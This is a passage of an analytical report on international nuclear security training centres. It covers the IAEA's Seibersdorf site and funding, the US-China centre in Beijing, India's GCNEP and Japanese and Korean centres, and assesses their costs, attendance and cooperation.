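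Members speak well of the network. The director of Algeria's centre called it "an invaluable source of information" for assessing needs and developing strategy, though he was speaking for the IAEA's tenth-anniversary article, which was unlikely to include criticism. At its 2024 annual meeting, the network launched a two-year programme in which 18 junior professionals from 17 states each complete a project for the network or its members. These projects require more of participants than attending a meeting does, and should produce work that others can examine.

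### The training site at Seibersdorf

The Nuclear Security Training and Demonstration Centre is part of the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf. It has about 2,000 square metres of space, and 15 donors had contributed €18 million by the time it opened. Two years later there were 17 donors, according to *IAEA Statement* (2025), a briefing to a UN Security Council committee by Vivian Okeke, head of the IAEA's New York office.

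By the end of 2024 the site offered 28 courses and workshops, most of which would be difficult to teach with slides alone. In a four-week course, for example, trainees install, connect, operate and maintain the equipment that protects a facility. Other courses teach people to run an alarm station, measure nuclear material, repair handheld detectors, collect evidence at a crime scene contaminated with radioactive material, or protect the radioactive sources that hospitals use to treat cancer. The IAEA has been adding a computer security operations centre, where trainees can learn to detect and respond to attacks on a nuclear facility's digital systems.

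Many countries already had training centres when the IAEA built its own site. The IAEA says it based the decision to build on an analysis of states' needs and of what centres in different regions could do, and that the site concentrates on training that national institutions don't commonly offer. This makes sense for training that needs expensive equipment. A country that trains a dozen alarm operators a year can't justify buying a full set of cameras, sensors and control desks for them to practise on, but a site that serves more than 100 countries can keep the same equipment in regular use.

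The argument is weaker for subjects that existing centres, such as the European Commission's, already teach well. The European Union told the IAEA's Board of Governors in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026) that the Commission's scientists were working with the agency to find "synergies" between the two sites. The first joint course, planned for November 2026, is on identifying radioactive material from the gamma rays it emits. This cooperation may prevent duplication, but it also shows that the two sites' subjects overlap.

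Trainees also have to travel to Austria and practise on equipment that their employers may not own. National centres can teach with the detectors and alarms that local officers use.

### How many people it trains

The site's catalogue gives a figure of 1,000 trainees a year, but actual numbers have been lower. The 46 events in the year to June 2025 drew just over 700 participants and experts. That total presumably includes lecturers, so the number of trainees was even lower.

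Okeke counts more than 1,000 people from 114 countries in the site's first two years, or somewhat over 500 a year, which is about half the catalogue's figure. The totals may not be fully comparable, since someone who attended two courses could be counted once in one total and twice in the other. A new site also needs time to develop its courses. But there is little sign of growth so far, because calendar year 2024 had 50 events and also just over 700 participants and experts.

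Class size accounts for much of the gap. An average event has about 15 people, including any experts, which is sensible when everyone needs a turn with the equipment. At that size, reaching 1,000 people a year would take about 65 events, or more than one a week. The IAEA could reach that number sooner with larger classes, but trainees would then spend more time watching each other. The IAEA also shows the site to officials and other visitors. More than 1,000 of them came in 2024, outnumbering the people who came for courses and workshops, so anyone reporting attendance at Seibersdorf needs to say whether the figure includes these visitors.

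The Seibersdorf site has already changed where the IAEA holds its training. International courses and workshops, which take people from several regions, made up 20 per cent of the agency's nuclear security training events in 2022 and 37 per cent in 2024. Seibersdorf hosted 34 of the 58 international events in 2024, and the European Union says the site again hosted more than half in 2025.

### Collaborating centres

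The IAEA also uses institutions that belong to its member states. These collaborating centres have signed agreements to support the agency's own programme through research, development or training. States join the NSSC Network, by contrast, to share experience with each other. An institution can be a collaborating centre and also take part in the network.

In 2024 the IAEA signed new nuclear security agreements with institutions in Brazil and Jordan and extended one with an institution in Russia. Such agreements can bring training closer to the people who need it and give the agency access to laboratories and specialists that it would otherwise have to pay for. However, the agency does not own these institutions, and they may put their own work first.

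Collaborating centres hosted 16 IAEA training events in nuclear security in 2024, down from 24 in 2023. The drop coincided with the first full year of teaching at Seibersdorf. The IAEA gives no reason for the drop, and one year's figures are not enough to show that the new site took work away from the centres. That would be a poor result, since the agency built Seibersdorf to add to what other institutions offer.

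### The IAEA's training as a whole

Seibersdorf accounts for less than a third of the IAEA's nuclear security training. In 2024 the agency held 157 courses, workshops and schools, about a quarter more than in 2023. Only eight of the 144 events in the year to June 2025 took place wholly or partly online. The two periods overlap by six months, so both totals include many of the same events.

From 2022 to 2024, 8,760 participants from 186 countries took part in 423 IAEA training activities. On average, each country sent about 16 people a year. That is useful for a regulator with a staff of ten, but makes little difference to a border service that needs to train 200 officers a year.

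The agency therefore puts a lot of effort into train-the-trainer courses and held eight in 2024, seven of them at Seibersdorf. It says these courses could increase the number of people trained "manyfold", but that depends on the new trainers going on to teach. The IAEA has also introduced a standard sequence of courses and is gradually replacing general training with courses for specific jobs. The sequence should make people less likely to take an advanced course on inspections before learning what the regulations require.

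Online modules reach more people, but users in the year to June 2025 completed fewer than two each on average. In 2024, 65 per cent of participants gave personal development as their main reason for taking the modules, while only 11 per cent of respondents said their national authority or institution required them to. Many users may be students or people hoping to enter the field, who are worth teaching but are not yet responsible for security.

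### How the Nuclear Security Fund pays for it

The IAEA pays for nuclear security from its regular budget, to which all member states must contribute, and from the voluntary Nuclear Security Fund. In 2024 the fund had 38 donors: 21 states, the European Union and 16 non-governmental organisations. Since the fund began, 48 states have contributed, but only 25 of them did so between 2020 and 2024.

The amount available for new projects varies widely from year to year. The table shows how much money from the fund the IAEA allotted to projects and what share it spent. The final column gives the IAEA's own total for 2024 and, for earlier years, an estimate calculated from the other two columns.

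| Year | Allotted (€ million) | Spending as a share of allotment | Spending (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 | 16% | about 15 |
| 2021 | 23 | 107% | about 25 |
| 2022 | 20 | 135% | about 27 |
| 2023 | 48 | 67% | about 32 |
| 2024 | 28 | 116% | 33 |

Spending rose every year even though the allotments went up and down. This is possible because the IAEA carries over unspent money. At the end of 2024 it had €67 million in reserve, about two years' spending at the 2024 level. The IAEA cites its high spending rates as evidence of efficiency. They show that it is using the money, but a rate above 100 per cent can mean only that donors gave less than usual that year.

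The 2023 allotment was large partly because donors were interested in the Seibersdorf site, which opened that October. In 2025 the IAEA was still considering how to finance the site over the long term.

The IAEA can use most contributions only for specific purposes. In 2024 it received €3.9 million that it could use across its nuclear security programme, up from €2 million in 2023. By its calculation, this flexible money made up 9 per cent of contributions in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2023.

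As a result, the IAEA can have a large reserve and still lack money for work its members have requested. At the start of 2025 it had a list of projects awaiting funding, and it said that donors' conditions prevented it from using existing contributions for them. Suppose a donor gives €1 million for courses on radiation detectors and several African states ask for help with transport security. The agency can't move the money, so it has to find another donor or tell those states to wait. It may also offer the courses donors prefer, even if states have set other priorities in their own plans.

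Donors have reason to attach conditions, since a ministry that pays for a particular course can find out whether it took place and who attended, while a contribution to a general programme is harder to trace. Some donors might give less if they had no say in how the IAEA used the money. The agency has tried to work around these conditions by combining contributions. In 2024 it paid for 49 per cent of its events with money from more than one source, up from 31 per cent in 2023. This can fill a gap in an event's budget, but staff then have to satisfy several sets of conditions for the same event.

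The IAEA sets its priorities in four-year plans. It prepared the Nuclear Security Plan for 2026–2029 in consultation with member states and intended to submit it to the Board of Governors in September 2025. The Australian ambassador Ian Biggs praised the "extensive consultation process" in *Agenda item 3* (2025), a statement to the Board that month. But agreement on priorities doesn't allow the IAEA to redirect money that donors have given for something else.

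In March 2026 the European Union told the Board that parts of the nuclear security programme still had a significant funding shortfall and asked other donors to give more. The EU has contributed nearly €67 million since 2003. It assigned its latest €7.2 million to training and other capacity building, support for Ukraine, and a fellowship programme for women studying nuclear subjects.

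## The centre the United States and China built in Beijing

A donor can also bypass the Nuclear Security Fund and build a centre directly with another government. The United States did this with China, an unusual partner for training assistance because it already had nuclear weapons, a growing reactor programme and enough money to build a centre itself. The campus opened in 2016 in a science park in Beijing's Fangshan District. Simon Thorpe (2026), a fellow at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington, thinks the two governments would find it very hard to build anything similar today.

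### From pledge to opening

The United States and China began working together on nuclear security in 2004, according to the US Department of Defense's *Defense, Energy Experts Aid China's Nuclear Security* (2011). They held a joint demonstration of security technology outside Beijing in 2005 and more than 15 workshops over the next five years or so. They also trained people at a small facility, which American officials wanted to replace with a larger one where guards could practise on realistic equipment.

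President Hu Jintao promised the centre at the first Nuclear Security Summit in April 2010, and the two countries signed the formal agreement in January 2011. The text of the agreement, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, gives that month for both signatures. The Department of Defense gives the day as 19 January, during Hu's state visit to Washington. The White House's *U.S., China Sign Agreement to Establish Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security* names the signatories as the US energy secretary, Steven Chu, and the chairman of the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA), Chen Qiufa. Sandia National Laboratories, in *Labs helps support physical protection system to train future nuclear security experts*, and the trade publication Exchange Monitor, in *New Nuclear Security Training Center Opens in China*, both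 date the agreement to 2010, probably because they confuse it with Hu's pledge.

The governments signed a second memorandum during the same visit, for a centre in Qinhuangdao where Chinese customs officers would learn to detect radiation. That was a separate project with a different Chinese partner, the customs administration (World Nuclear News, *USA and China cooperate on nuclear security*, 2011).

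American officials expected the Beijing centre to be complete by 2012, but construction began only in 2013. U.S. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz remembered the site as an empty field. He returned for the opening on 18 March 2016, about two weeks before the last Nuclear Security Summit. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear* (2016), officials described the centre as a major achievement for China ahead of that summit. The approaching summit probably helped to get the building finished.

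### Who did the work

Under the memorandum, the two governments would design, fund and establish the centre together, and China would then take responsibility for running it. They also planned to carry out the first phase of the systematic approach to training, analysing the training needs and job tasks of China's nuclear sites before deciding what the centre should teach. After the centre opened, they would meet at least once a year to discuss how well their cooperation was working.

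The State Nuclear Security Technology Center (SNSTC), part of the CAEA, was responsible for the work on the Chinese side. It built and maintains the site and hired full-time staff to write and teach the courses, according to *An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016), a joint paper by American and Chinese specialists who worked on the project. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, supplied measuring instruments and helped with course material and teaching in the first period of operation.

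Much of the American expertise came from four national laboratories: Sandia, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. They and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency provided equipment and helped with the design. Sandia's specialists advised the Chinese on the alarms, barriers and other protection for a mock nuclear material processing plant.

Sandia's approach to such a design is to compare the time intruders need to steal the material or sabotage the plant with the time guards need to stop them. The guards' time must be shorter. Suppose intruders set off a sensor at the outer fence, then take two minutes to reach the building, three to break through its door and four to open the vault. Guards who can respond in seven minutes will stop them, because they have nine. If the only sensor is on the vault, the guards have four minutes and arrive too late, even though the walls and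 doors are just as strong. A trainee who works through this at a mock plant can see why a designer might spend money on an earlier alarm instead of a thicker door.

### Who paid

*Nuclear training center on display* (Dong, 2016), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports that China provided 65 per cent of the money "to establish" the centre and the United States 35 per cent. These figures therefore exclude the cost of running it since. Dong gives no total, and does not explain whether the American share includes donated instruments and laboratory staff time, or whether the Chinese share includes the land. The article also places the centre in north-east Beijing, although Fangshan is in the south-west, so it isn't reliable on every detail.

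The split is still plausible. When the governments signed the memorandum, *U.S. and China Collaborate on Nuclear Security*, a summary by the American foundation Ploughshares, reported that China would pay most of the budget and the United States would provide technology and expertise. The memorandum does not specify how costs would be divided. The two sides were to agree in writing, before each phase, who would do what and how much money was available.

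If Dong's figures are right, China spent about $1.86 on establishing the centre for every American dollar. China's share of the cost over the centre's life must be larger, because it took over the running costs. In Conner's fictional Centralia, set-up made up 11 per cent of costs over ten years. If the same were true in Beijing, the American share of set-up costs, 35 per cent, would be about 4 per cent of the total. The actual figure is probably higher, since a new campus costs much more than Centralia's refurbished classrooms and the United States went on helping with courses for a time.

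### The campus and its exercises

The centre has 28,000 square metres of facilities on eight hectares, according to Gaspar's IAEA article *China's Nuclear Security Technology Centre supports international training efforts*. That is 14 times the floor space of the agency's site at Seibersdorf. Besides the mock plant, it has a firing range, a virtual shooting range, a simulated bunker, a room for emergency exercises, a field for testing fences and sensors, an exhibition hall and a dormitory. Gaspar notes that countries with smaller nuclear programmes may not need such a large centre.

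In one exercise, trainees account for mock nuclear material to confirm that nobody has stolen any. The basic calculation is the same as at a real plant:

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose the store opened the month with 50 kilograms, received 10 and shipped 20. It should now hold 40. The trainees measure 39.6 kilograms in the containers, so 0.4 kilograms is unaccounted for. Before suspecting theft, they have to look for residues, because powder collects in pipes and filters as a plant operates. If they find 0.3 kilograms there, the remaining 0.1 may be no more than measurement error. A thief who took very small amounts could stay within that error for a long time, so the quality of the measurements matters a great deal.

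The United States gave the centre measuring instruments. Some are for destructive analysis, in which a chemist uses up a small sample to find out exactly what it contains, often with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. Others are for nondestructive analysis, which measures the radiation coming through the wall of a closed container and is quicker but usually less precise. The NNSA also supplied certified reference materials, which are samples of known composition that trainees measure to check whether their instruments are accurate.

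Guards do more physical exercises, such as shooting laser pistols at moving human-shaped targets and climbing over wire fences. In 2011 David Huizenga, a senior NNSA official, said he wanted them to practise, for example, how to respond when an alarm goes off on the fence around a store of nuclear material. A guard who has only heard a lecture may run to the fence, when it could be better to block the way to the store.

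The centre also tests security equipment before it goes into use. Its environmental laboratory can reproduce extreme heat and cold, high humidity, sand and dust, salty mist, vibration, ageing and electromagnetic fields (IAEA, 2019), and it has a rain simulator. A camera that works in a showroom may fail after a winter on a desert fence or a summer by the sea. Few countries could justify such a laboratory for their own purchases, so testing may be the centre's most useful service to states that already have their own courses.

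### The people it has trained

By about the beginning of 2020, more than 3,000 participants had completed the centre's courses, roughly 800 a year, which is somewhat more than at Seibersdorf. They came from nuclear facilities, including power plants, and from law enforcement agencies. Nearly three quarters were Chinese and 800 came from abroad, though Gaspar does not list their countries. The centre's main work in those years was evidently to train China's own staff, although both governments often presented it as a centre for the whole region.

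In July 2026, the state-run Global Times reported in *IAEA review team recognizes comprehensive improvements in China's nuclear security regime* that China had trained nearly 4,000 professionals from 72 countries, according to Li Ziping, a director-general at the CAEA. His figure covers all of China's nuclear security training for other countries, some of which may have taken place outside the centre, so it can't be compared with Gaspar's 800 to show how fast the centre has grown.

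Li was speaking after a second team of experts organised by the IAEA had reviewed China's physical protection. The first team visited in 2017, a year after the centre opened, and recommended, among other things, that China invest more in nuclear security personnel, so the large new training campus had evidently not solved that problem. The second team found comprehensive improvements, according to the CAEA, but Li credited changes in law, regulation, research and international cooperation. These statements do not show how much the centre contributed.

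### What each government wanted

China needed trained people for its growing nuclear industry, and it got modern instruments and direct help from laboratories with decades of experience. It also gained some prestige. At the 2016 summit, China put the centre at the front of its national pavilion, where Moniz called it "a good model" for others.

American officials' simplest aim was to make theft of nuclear material less likely. "It's in our national interest that everybody's nuclear materials are secure," said Nick Winowich, an engineer at Sandia. Yaegle and colleagues add that the centre gave both countries a way to influence how others in the Asia-Pacific region apply security and safeguards. American officials also hoped for better relations with China in general. According to the Associated Press' *US China stepping up nuclear security* (2011), the United States had spent billions on similar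 work with Russia, often to encourage political cooperation, and saw the centre as an opening for wider security cooperation with China.

China keeps much of its weapon-usable material in its military programme, but the United States built the centre with the CAEA, which Huizenga described as largely "the nonweapons side". He hoped that good practice would spread indirectly from the CAEA to "the defense people". That may have happened, since guards at civilian and military sites have similar jobs, but the United States had no way to check.

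### Objections and the limits Congress set

China could afford its own centre, and Hu had promised one before the United States agreed to contribute. American taxpayers may therefore have bought instruments that China would otherwise have bought itself. But the United States paid the smaller share and got a say in the design and the courses, which it would not have had if China had built the centre alone. Whether this was good value depends on how different the centre would otherwise have been, which nobody can observe. Golan-Vilella, in *U.S.-China Cooperation Demonstrates Need for Congress to Fully Fund Nuclear Security*, used the 2011 agreement to argue that Congress should fund nuclear security work in full.

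Teaching a rival how to protect nuclear material could also reveal how the United States protects its own, particularly as the Department of Energy uses Sandia's design method at its own sites. An attacker would gain little from the general method and more from knowing where the sensors are and how quickly the guards respond at a particular site, details a course can easily leave out. The memorandum rules out any exchange of classified information, restricts sensitive information to people who need it, and bars either side from passing on equipment without the supplier's written consent.

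These rules depend largely on trust, because China runs the site and the memorandum does not provide for American inspections. A mass spectrometer used for training can also measure samples for a weapons programme. However, China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and had long been able to make such measurements, so a few more instruments probably added little risk.

Congress did limit one source of money, but for another reason. The Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme began as a way to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* describes how the Pentagon and the Department of Energy later sought to extend this kind of work to other countries through centres of excellence. In December 2016, nine months after the Beijing centre opened, Congress restricted what the programme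 could do in China. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Pentagon has to commit the money in half-yearly instalments and report to Congress at least 15 days before each one. The reports must cover:

- whether China has acted to arrest Li Fangwei, whom federal prosecutors in New York indicted in 2014, and to disrupt his proliferation activities;
- whether China has supplied other countries with items for ballistic missiles, in certain cases;
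- which diplomatic protests or other formal representations the two governments have exchanged on these subjects.

Congress was evidently worried about Chinese missile exports, not about the centre's price or what its trainees might learn. The rule slows spending but does not forbid it. Congress was stricter with Russia, where the Pentagon can spend the programme's money only if a law specifically authorises the activity. The China rule came too late to affect construction, and it does not apply to the Department of Energy, which led the American work. Using the rule to put pressure on China has a drawback, since the United States also benefits when Chinese guards do their job well.

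### The building and the relationship

The centre has continued to work with the IAEA as relations between Beijing and Washington have worsened. In 2019 it hosted the annual meeting of the NSSC Network. That September the CAEA signed a four-year agreement under which the SNSTC and another Chinese institute became an IAEA collaborating centre for research, testing and training. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a nuclear security collaborating centre in China, probably the same one, signed an extension in 2025. None of this work needs American approval, and the centre has not depended on an American operating budget because China has run the site from the start.

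Official cooperation between the two governments has fared much worse. NTI (2026) writes that strategic competition has "derailed official engagement on nuclear security", and Thorpe adds that official communication channels are down. The arrangement is still formally in place. The U.S. Department of Energy listed the memorandum as "Active" in its register of agreements in November 2025, and Li named the United States in 2026 among the countries with which China has set up bilateral cooperation on nuclear security. But the memorandum has no expiry date, so it can stay in force for years without any joint courses, until one side gives notice or both agree to end it.

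The remaining cooperation is mostly conversation between experts. NTI, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the SNSTC run an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security that began in 2018. The Chinese side is closer to official, because the SNSTC belongs to a government agency. The dialogue's first in-person meeting since the pandemic took place at the centre in January 2024 (NTI, 2024). The next reported meeting, in October 2025, included people from a strategic research centre of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (NTI, 2025). The academy develops China's nuclear weapons, so the dialogue has reached some of the defence specialists whom Huizenga could only hope to influence indirectly, although a two-day discussion cannot replace training.

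The dialogue returned to the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. Its three themes were AI, the security of new reactor types, and international rules, including a shared view that armed forces should never attack nuclear facilities. The experts discussed using AI to test a site's defences against more realistic threats, detect intruders, manage data and keep better track of nuclear material, especially in transit. They also saw risks that attackers could use AI to damage critical computer systems, that staff could come to rely on it too much, and that the software could make mistakes.

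Thorpe reports that the participants agreed that people must stay involved at every stage when a nuclear facility uses AI, that the IAEA needs the money and authority to govern such uses, and that states with growing nuclear programmes should make AI safety training a priority. The first point can be hard to apply. Software that sorts the alarms from a fence saves little work if an operator has to check every alarm it dismisses, but if the operator checks only the alarms it passes on, an intruder whom the software mistakes for a fox may get through without anyone looking.

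Experts from the two countries had also discussed AI and nuclear energy at a separate unofficial meeting in Vienna in December 2025. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's summary, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), they thought China and the United States could jointly help other countries use AI to run nuclear plants more safely and securely. They also said that mutual suspicion and economic competition were limiting cooperation. The Beijing centre has the classrooms and foreign trainees for such a project, but the experts could not commit either government to pay for it.

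## India's Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership and other nationally run centres

India promised a centre at the same 2010 summit as China but paid for it alone. The Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership (GCNEP) is near Bahadurgarh in Haryana, a short drive from Delhi, and belongs to India's Department of Atomic Energy. National institutions also run centres in Japan, South Korea, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Most of these centres also teach subjects other than nuclear security, and those subjects make up much of GCNEP's work.

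### Five schools

Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the Indian centre in Washington on 13 April 2010. That August, a minister told parliament that the state would own and manage it and that foreigners could take part through academic exchanges, training and research (Government of India, *Nuclear Security Summit*, 2010). By December the government had chosen a site of nearly 200 acres, about ten times the area of the Beijing campus, close to Delhi's airport for the convenience of visitors.

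The first plan, in the Government of India's *Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership* (2010), had four fields of work, and the department later added a fifth. Ranajit Kumar, a security specialist at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Mumbai, described the resulting five schools at an Indian–American workshop in October 2012. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Importance of People in Securing Civilian Nuclear Facilities* (2013) records what each was to do:

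- The School of Nuclear Security Studies teaches physical protection and guards' response to an attack, and tests sensors.
- The School of Nuclear Material Characterization Studies teaches people to measure and account for nuclear material.
- The School of Radiological Safety Studies covers radiation monitoring, emergencies and the search for lost sources.
- The School of Advanced Nuclear Energy System Studies works on reactor designs and their risks.
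- The School for Studies on Applications of Radioisotopes and Radiation Technologies deals with uses such as sterilising medical products and treating spices.

Only the first school focuses mainly on security, although the work on material accounting and lost sources also contributes to security. Treating spices has much less to do with it. Kumar said the department wanted a "complete" centre and that, to be viable, the centre had to bring nuclear technology to the public, including people living nearby.

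### What "partnership" means

The Department of Atomic Energy set up the centre itself, as a centre for partnership in nuclear technology, according to its *Global Centre of Nuclear Energy Partnership (GCNEP) in Haryana* (2023). In August 2023, the MP Deepender Singh Hooda asked whether it was a multinational facility and, if so, which countries belonged to it. The minister, Jitendra Singh, replied that it was not. Manmohan Singh's 2010 speech had described a facility "based on international participation", which could suggest shared ownership.

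By 2016 the centre had signed memoranda of understanding with the United States, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the IAEA. By August 2025 it had signed them with 17 countries and international agencies, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Role of Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership* (2025). The agreement with the IAEA allows specialists nominated by the agency to use the centre's training facilities. India and the United States have extended their agreement for ten years, as World Nuclear News reported in *India, USA extend nuclear cooperation partnership*.

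India decides what to build at its centre and pays for it, while its partners can send lecturers, propose joint workshops or nominate participants. In Beijing, two governments designed and paid for the centre together. India's arrangement allowed it to work with Washington and Moscow at the same time, and a quarrel with one partner need not affect the others. The number of agreements doesn't show how much the partners contribute, because a country can sign a memorandum and then send nobody for years.

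### Construction and delays

Kumar told the 2012 workshop that the first level of construction was already complete, but World Nuclear News' *India extends training opportunities through IAEA* dates the start of construction to January 2014. Kumar may have been referring to preparatory work on the site.

The department built the centre in two phases. The first cost 142 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) and was complete in March 2017, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Status of Work on GCNEP* (2018). The campus opened the following month. The second phase had an approved budget of 811 crore and a deadline of 30 September 2020. The first phase therefore represented about 15 per cent of the planned spending.

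Hooda asked again in February 2023, more than two years after that deadline. In the Department of Atomic Energy's *Status of work of the Global Centre for Nuclear Energy Partnership* (2023), the minister said that work on the second phase had started and set a new deadline of 30 September 2023. He also put the "total investment made" at 953.08 crore rupees, or about $115 million at the exchange rate then. That figure is the sum of the two phases' budgets, so it must be planned rather than actual spending.

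Six months later the deadline had moved to 30 September 2025, five years after the original one. When Hooda asked whether there was any delay, the minister gave the new date without mentioning the earlier ones. The pandemic probably caused some of the delay, but the department gave no explanation. The Beijing centre also opened about four years late, so delays can occur whether a country owns a centre alone or works with a foreign partner.

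In March 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, inaugurated the S N Bose Building at a ceremony in New Delhi rather than on the campus. The building has laboratories for the specialised schools. The Department of Atomic Energy's *DG IAEA Inaugurates S N Bose Building* (2025) doesn't say whether the building completed the second phase.

### The security courses

India began training its guards under the centre's name long before the campus opened. GCNEP and BARC held their first national course on physical protection in Mumbai in February 2013 and the second in March 2014. GCNEP's *2nd National Training Course on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* describes the second in unusual detail. The course lasted five days and had 51 participants. Of these, 20 were the department's security officers and 31 came from the Central Industrial Security Force, which guards most of India's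 civilian nuclear sites.

Twenty lecturers from Indian nuclear bodies and the security force taught the course. It had 14 lecture sessions, five special lectures and three sessions of quizzes and videos, but only one group exercise, in which participants designed and evaluated the protection of an imaginary facility. Participants also spent half a day at BARC watching demonstrations of security equipment. Most said the course would be very useful in their work. Such feedback is the first of the IAEA's four levels of evaluation.

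The organisers promised to repeat the course every year and seem to have done so for a while, since the seventh took place in April 2019. The eighth followed in July 2022, after the pandemic, and the centre's lists for 2024 and for January to May 2025 do not include another. If all eight courses were about as large as the second, they trained some 400 people.

Some of those people may no longer guard nuclear sites. At the 2012 workshop, a participant asked whether the Central Industrial Security Force moved trained guards on after two and a half years and then had to train replacements. Kumar said that a selected group would typically spend at least ten years at the department's sites, though not always at the same one, but that there was no formal agreement on this.

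### Foreign trainees and the missing totals

The clearest figure for foreign participation is now ten years old. The Government of India's *National Progress Report* (2016), submitted to the last Nuclear Security Summit, says that GCNEP had held more than 30 international and regional programmes for over 300 participants from around 30 countries. The programmes were spread over more than five years, so they averaged about ten people each and no more than about 60 people a year, compared with roughly 200 foreigners a year at the Beijing centre in its first years.

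The August 2025 answer to parliament gives no number of trainees, Indian or foreign. According to the answer, the centre had held international programmes on its campus since 2017 and had conducted more than 100 programmes in all, including national ones. The total probably includes events from before 2017, though the answer doesn't make this clear. If the total started in 2017, the centre would have averaged about 12 programmes a year, more than it listed in any of the five years in the table below.

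GCNEP uses the word "programme" for very different activities. Of the 14 it listed in 2015, seven were talks for schoolchildren, with titles such as "Atoms in the Service of Mankind", while another was a five-day international course on insider threats. A simple count of programmes therefore gives a school talk the same weight as a five-day security course.

Later lists give a better idea of the centre's work on its own campus. The table includes every listed event from five of the years since the centre opened. Events that the security school held jointly with another school appear under the security school, and only events that the centre called training courses or training programmes count as training courses.

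| Year | All events | Security school's events | Security training courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025, to May | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 16 | 5 |

By this count, the security school held about half of the events. Including other schools' events on police response, emergencies, material accounting and the analysis of material would raise the security share to 20 of 33. But only five of the 33 were security training courses. The rest of the security school's events were workshops, technical exchanges and meetings, which can be valuable but mostly suit people who already know the subject. In July 2024, for example, GCNEP held an exchange with American specialists on simulating the software of an alarm station.

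The United States took part in 15 of the 33 events and the IAEA in eight. Ten of the security school's 16 events were with American or British specialists. In 2021 GCNEP held only two events, both online with the United States, and Britain joined one of them. In practice, the partnership has largely been an exchange between states with advanced nuclear programmes. India gains from this contact with countries that have long experience of protecting nuclear material, but a small regulator elsewhere in Asia does not.

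States that need basic training have had fewer opportunities. The table lists only four security events intended mainly for other countries' staff or for an international class. In 2019, GCNEP hosted an IAEA train-the-trainer course on physical protection and gave an organisation it calls BAEC, presumably the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission, a two-week course on protecting facilities and responding to emergencies. It hosted an IAEA workshop on security culture in 2022 and an IAEA course on protecting radioactive material in transport in 2024.

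### The six-month engineering course

The department introduced a Certificate Course in Nuclear Engineering at the March 2025 ceremony. It plans to admit 40 foreign and 10 Indian participants per batch and to open the course to every state that has signed an agreement with the centre. The course would be GCNEP's most substantial offer to other countries so far, since a single batch would include more than a tenth as many foreign participants as the centre reported for its first five years.

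The course would also shift the centre further from security. The department says it covers reactor physics, the fuel cycle, radiological safety, safeguards and new applications of nuclear technology, but doesn't mention physical protection or the response to theft. Fifty people studying for 26 weeks would spend as much time in training as the participants in about 25 national security courses of the size held in 2014. One such batch a year would therefore make GCNEP mainly a school of nuclear engineering, measured by trainees' time. GCNEP had listed no batches by May 2025.

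GCNEP is a general nuclear training and research centre with an active security school. This breadth is reasonable, since a country that operates reactors needs engineers as well as guards. But its total of more than 100 programmes and its budget of 953 crore rupees cover the whole centre, so neither figure measures India's training in nuclear security.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan opened its Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security (ISCN) much sooner, in December 2010, eight months after promising it at the Washington summit. Robertson and Noro, who worked there, call it Japan's centre of excellence for nuclear security. The ISCN was part of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the country's main nuclear research institute, which already had specialists and offices, so the government didn't need to wait for a new campus.

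By July 2013, 1,178 people from 33 countries, including Japan, had attended ISCN's courses, or about 450 a year, according to a presentation by JAEA (2013). One group of courses dealt with technical skills and another with the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. ISCN staff also held two- to three-day seminars in countries such as Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, partly to find out what help each country wanted.

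Japan's education and science ministry subsidised ISCN, according to JAEA's five-year review of the centre's training, *核不拡散・核セキュリティ分野の人材育成に関わる5年間の総括と今後について* (2015). The United States' NNSA helped develop ISCN's training in physical protection from 2011. ISCN has since merged with JAEA's general centre for nuclear training, according to JAEA's *Greetings from the Director*. The merged centre also runs a programme for Asian instructors in nuclear technology that JAEA began in 1996, so its scope is now broader, as GCNEP's has been from the start.

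South Korea's International Nuclear Nonproliferation and Security Academy (INSA) opened in Daejeon in February 2014. It belongs to the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control (KINAC), which supports the country's nuclear regulator. Two papers by its staff differ on when the government promised to create the academy. *KINAC/INSA International Training Activities and Lessons Learned* (Kim, 2016) traces it to a presidential pledge at the 2010 summit, while *An Analysis of International Training Courses on Nuclear Security in Korea* (Lee, 2018) gives the 2012 Seoul summit. KINAC wrote a planning report for the academy in 2010, which supports the earlier date.

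KINAC started training people before either summit. From 2009 to 2013 it ran a test site where specialists developed technical standards for physical protection and taught others to apply them. Kim (2014), in *Design and Installation of Integrated Security Equipment Control System (ISECS)*, says that moving and enlarging this site was a main part of the plan for INSA. The new outdoor area has four zones: one with radiation monitors like those at ports, one with the same cameras and sensors as a nuclear power plant, one for newer equipment, and one where staff can simulate an intrusion or try to break through a barrier. A regulator can use such tests to decide, for example, how long a fence should delay an intruder for a power company to be allowed to rely on it.

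### Pakistan and Kazakhstan

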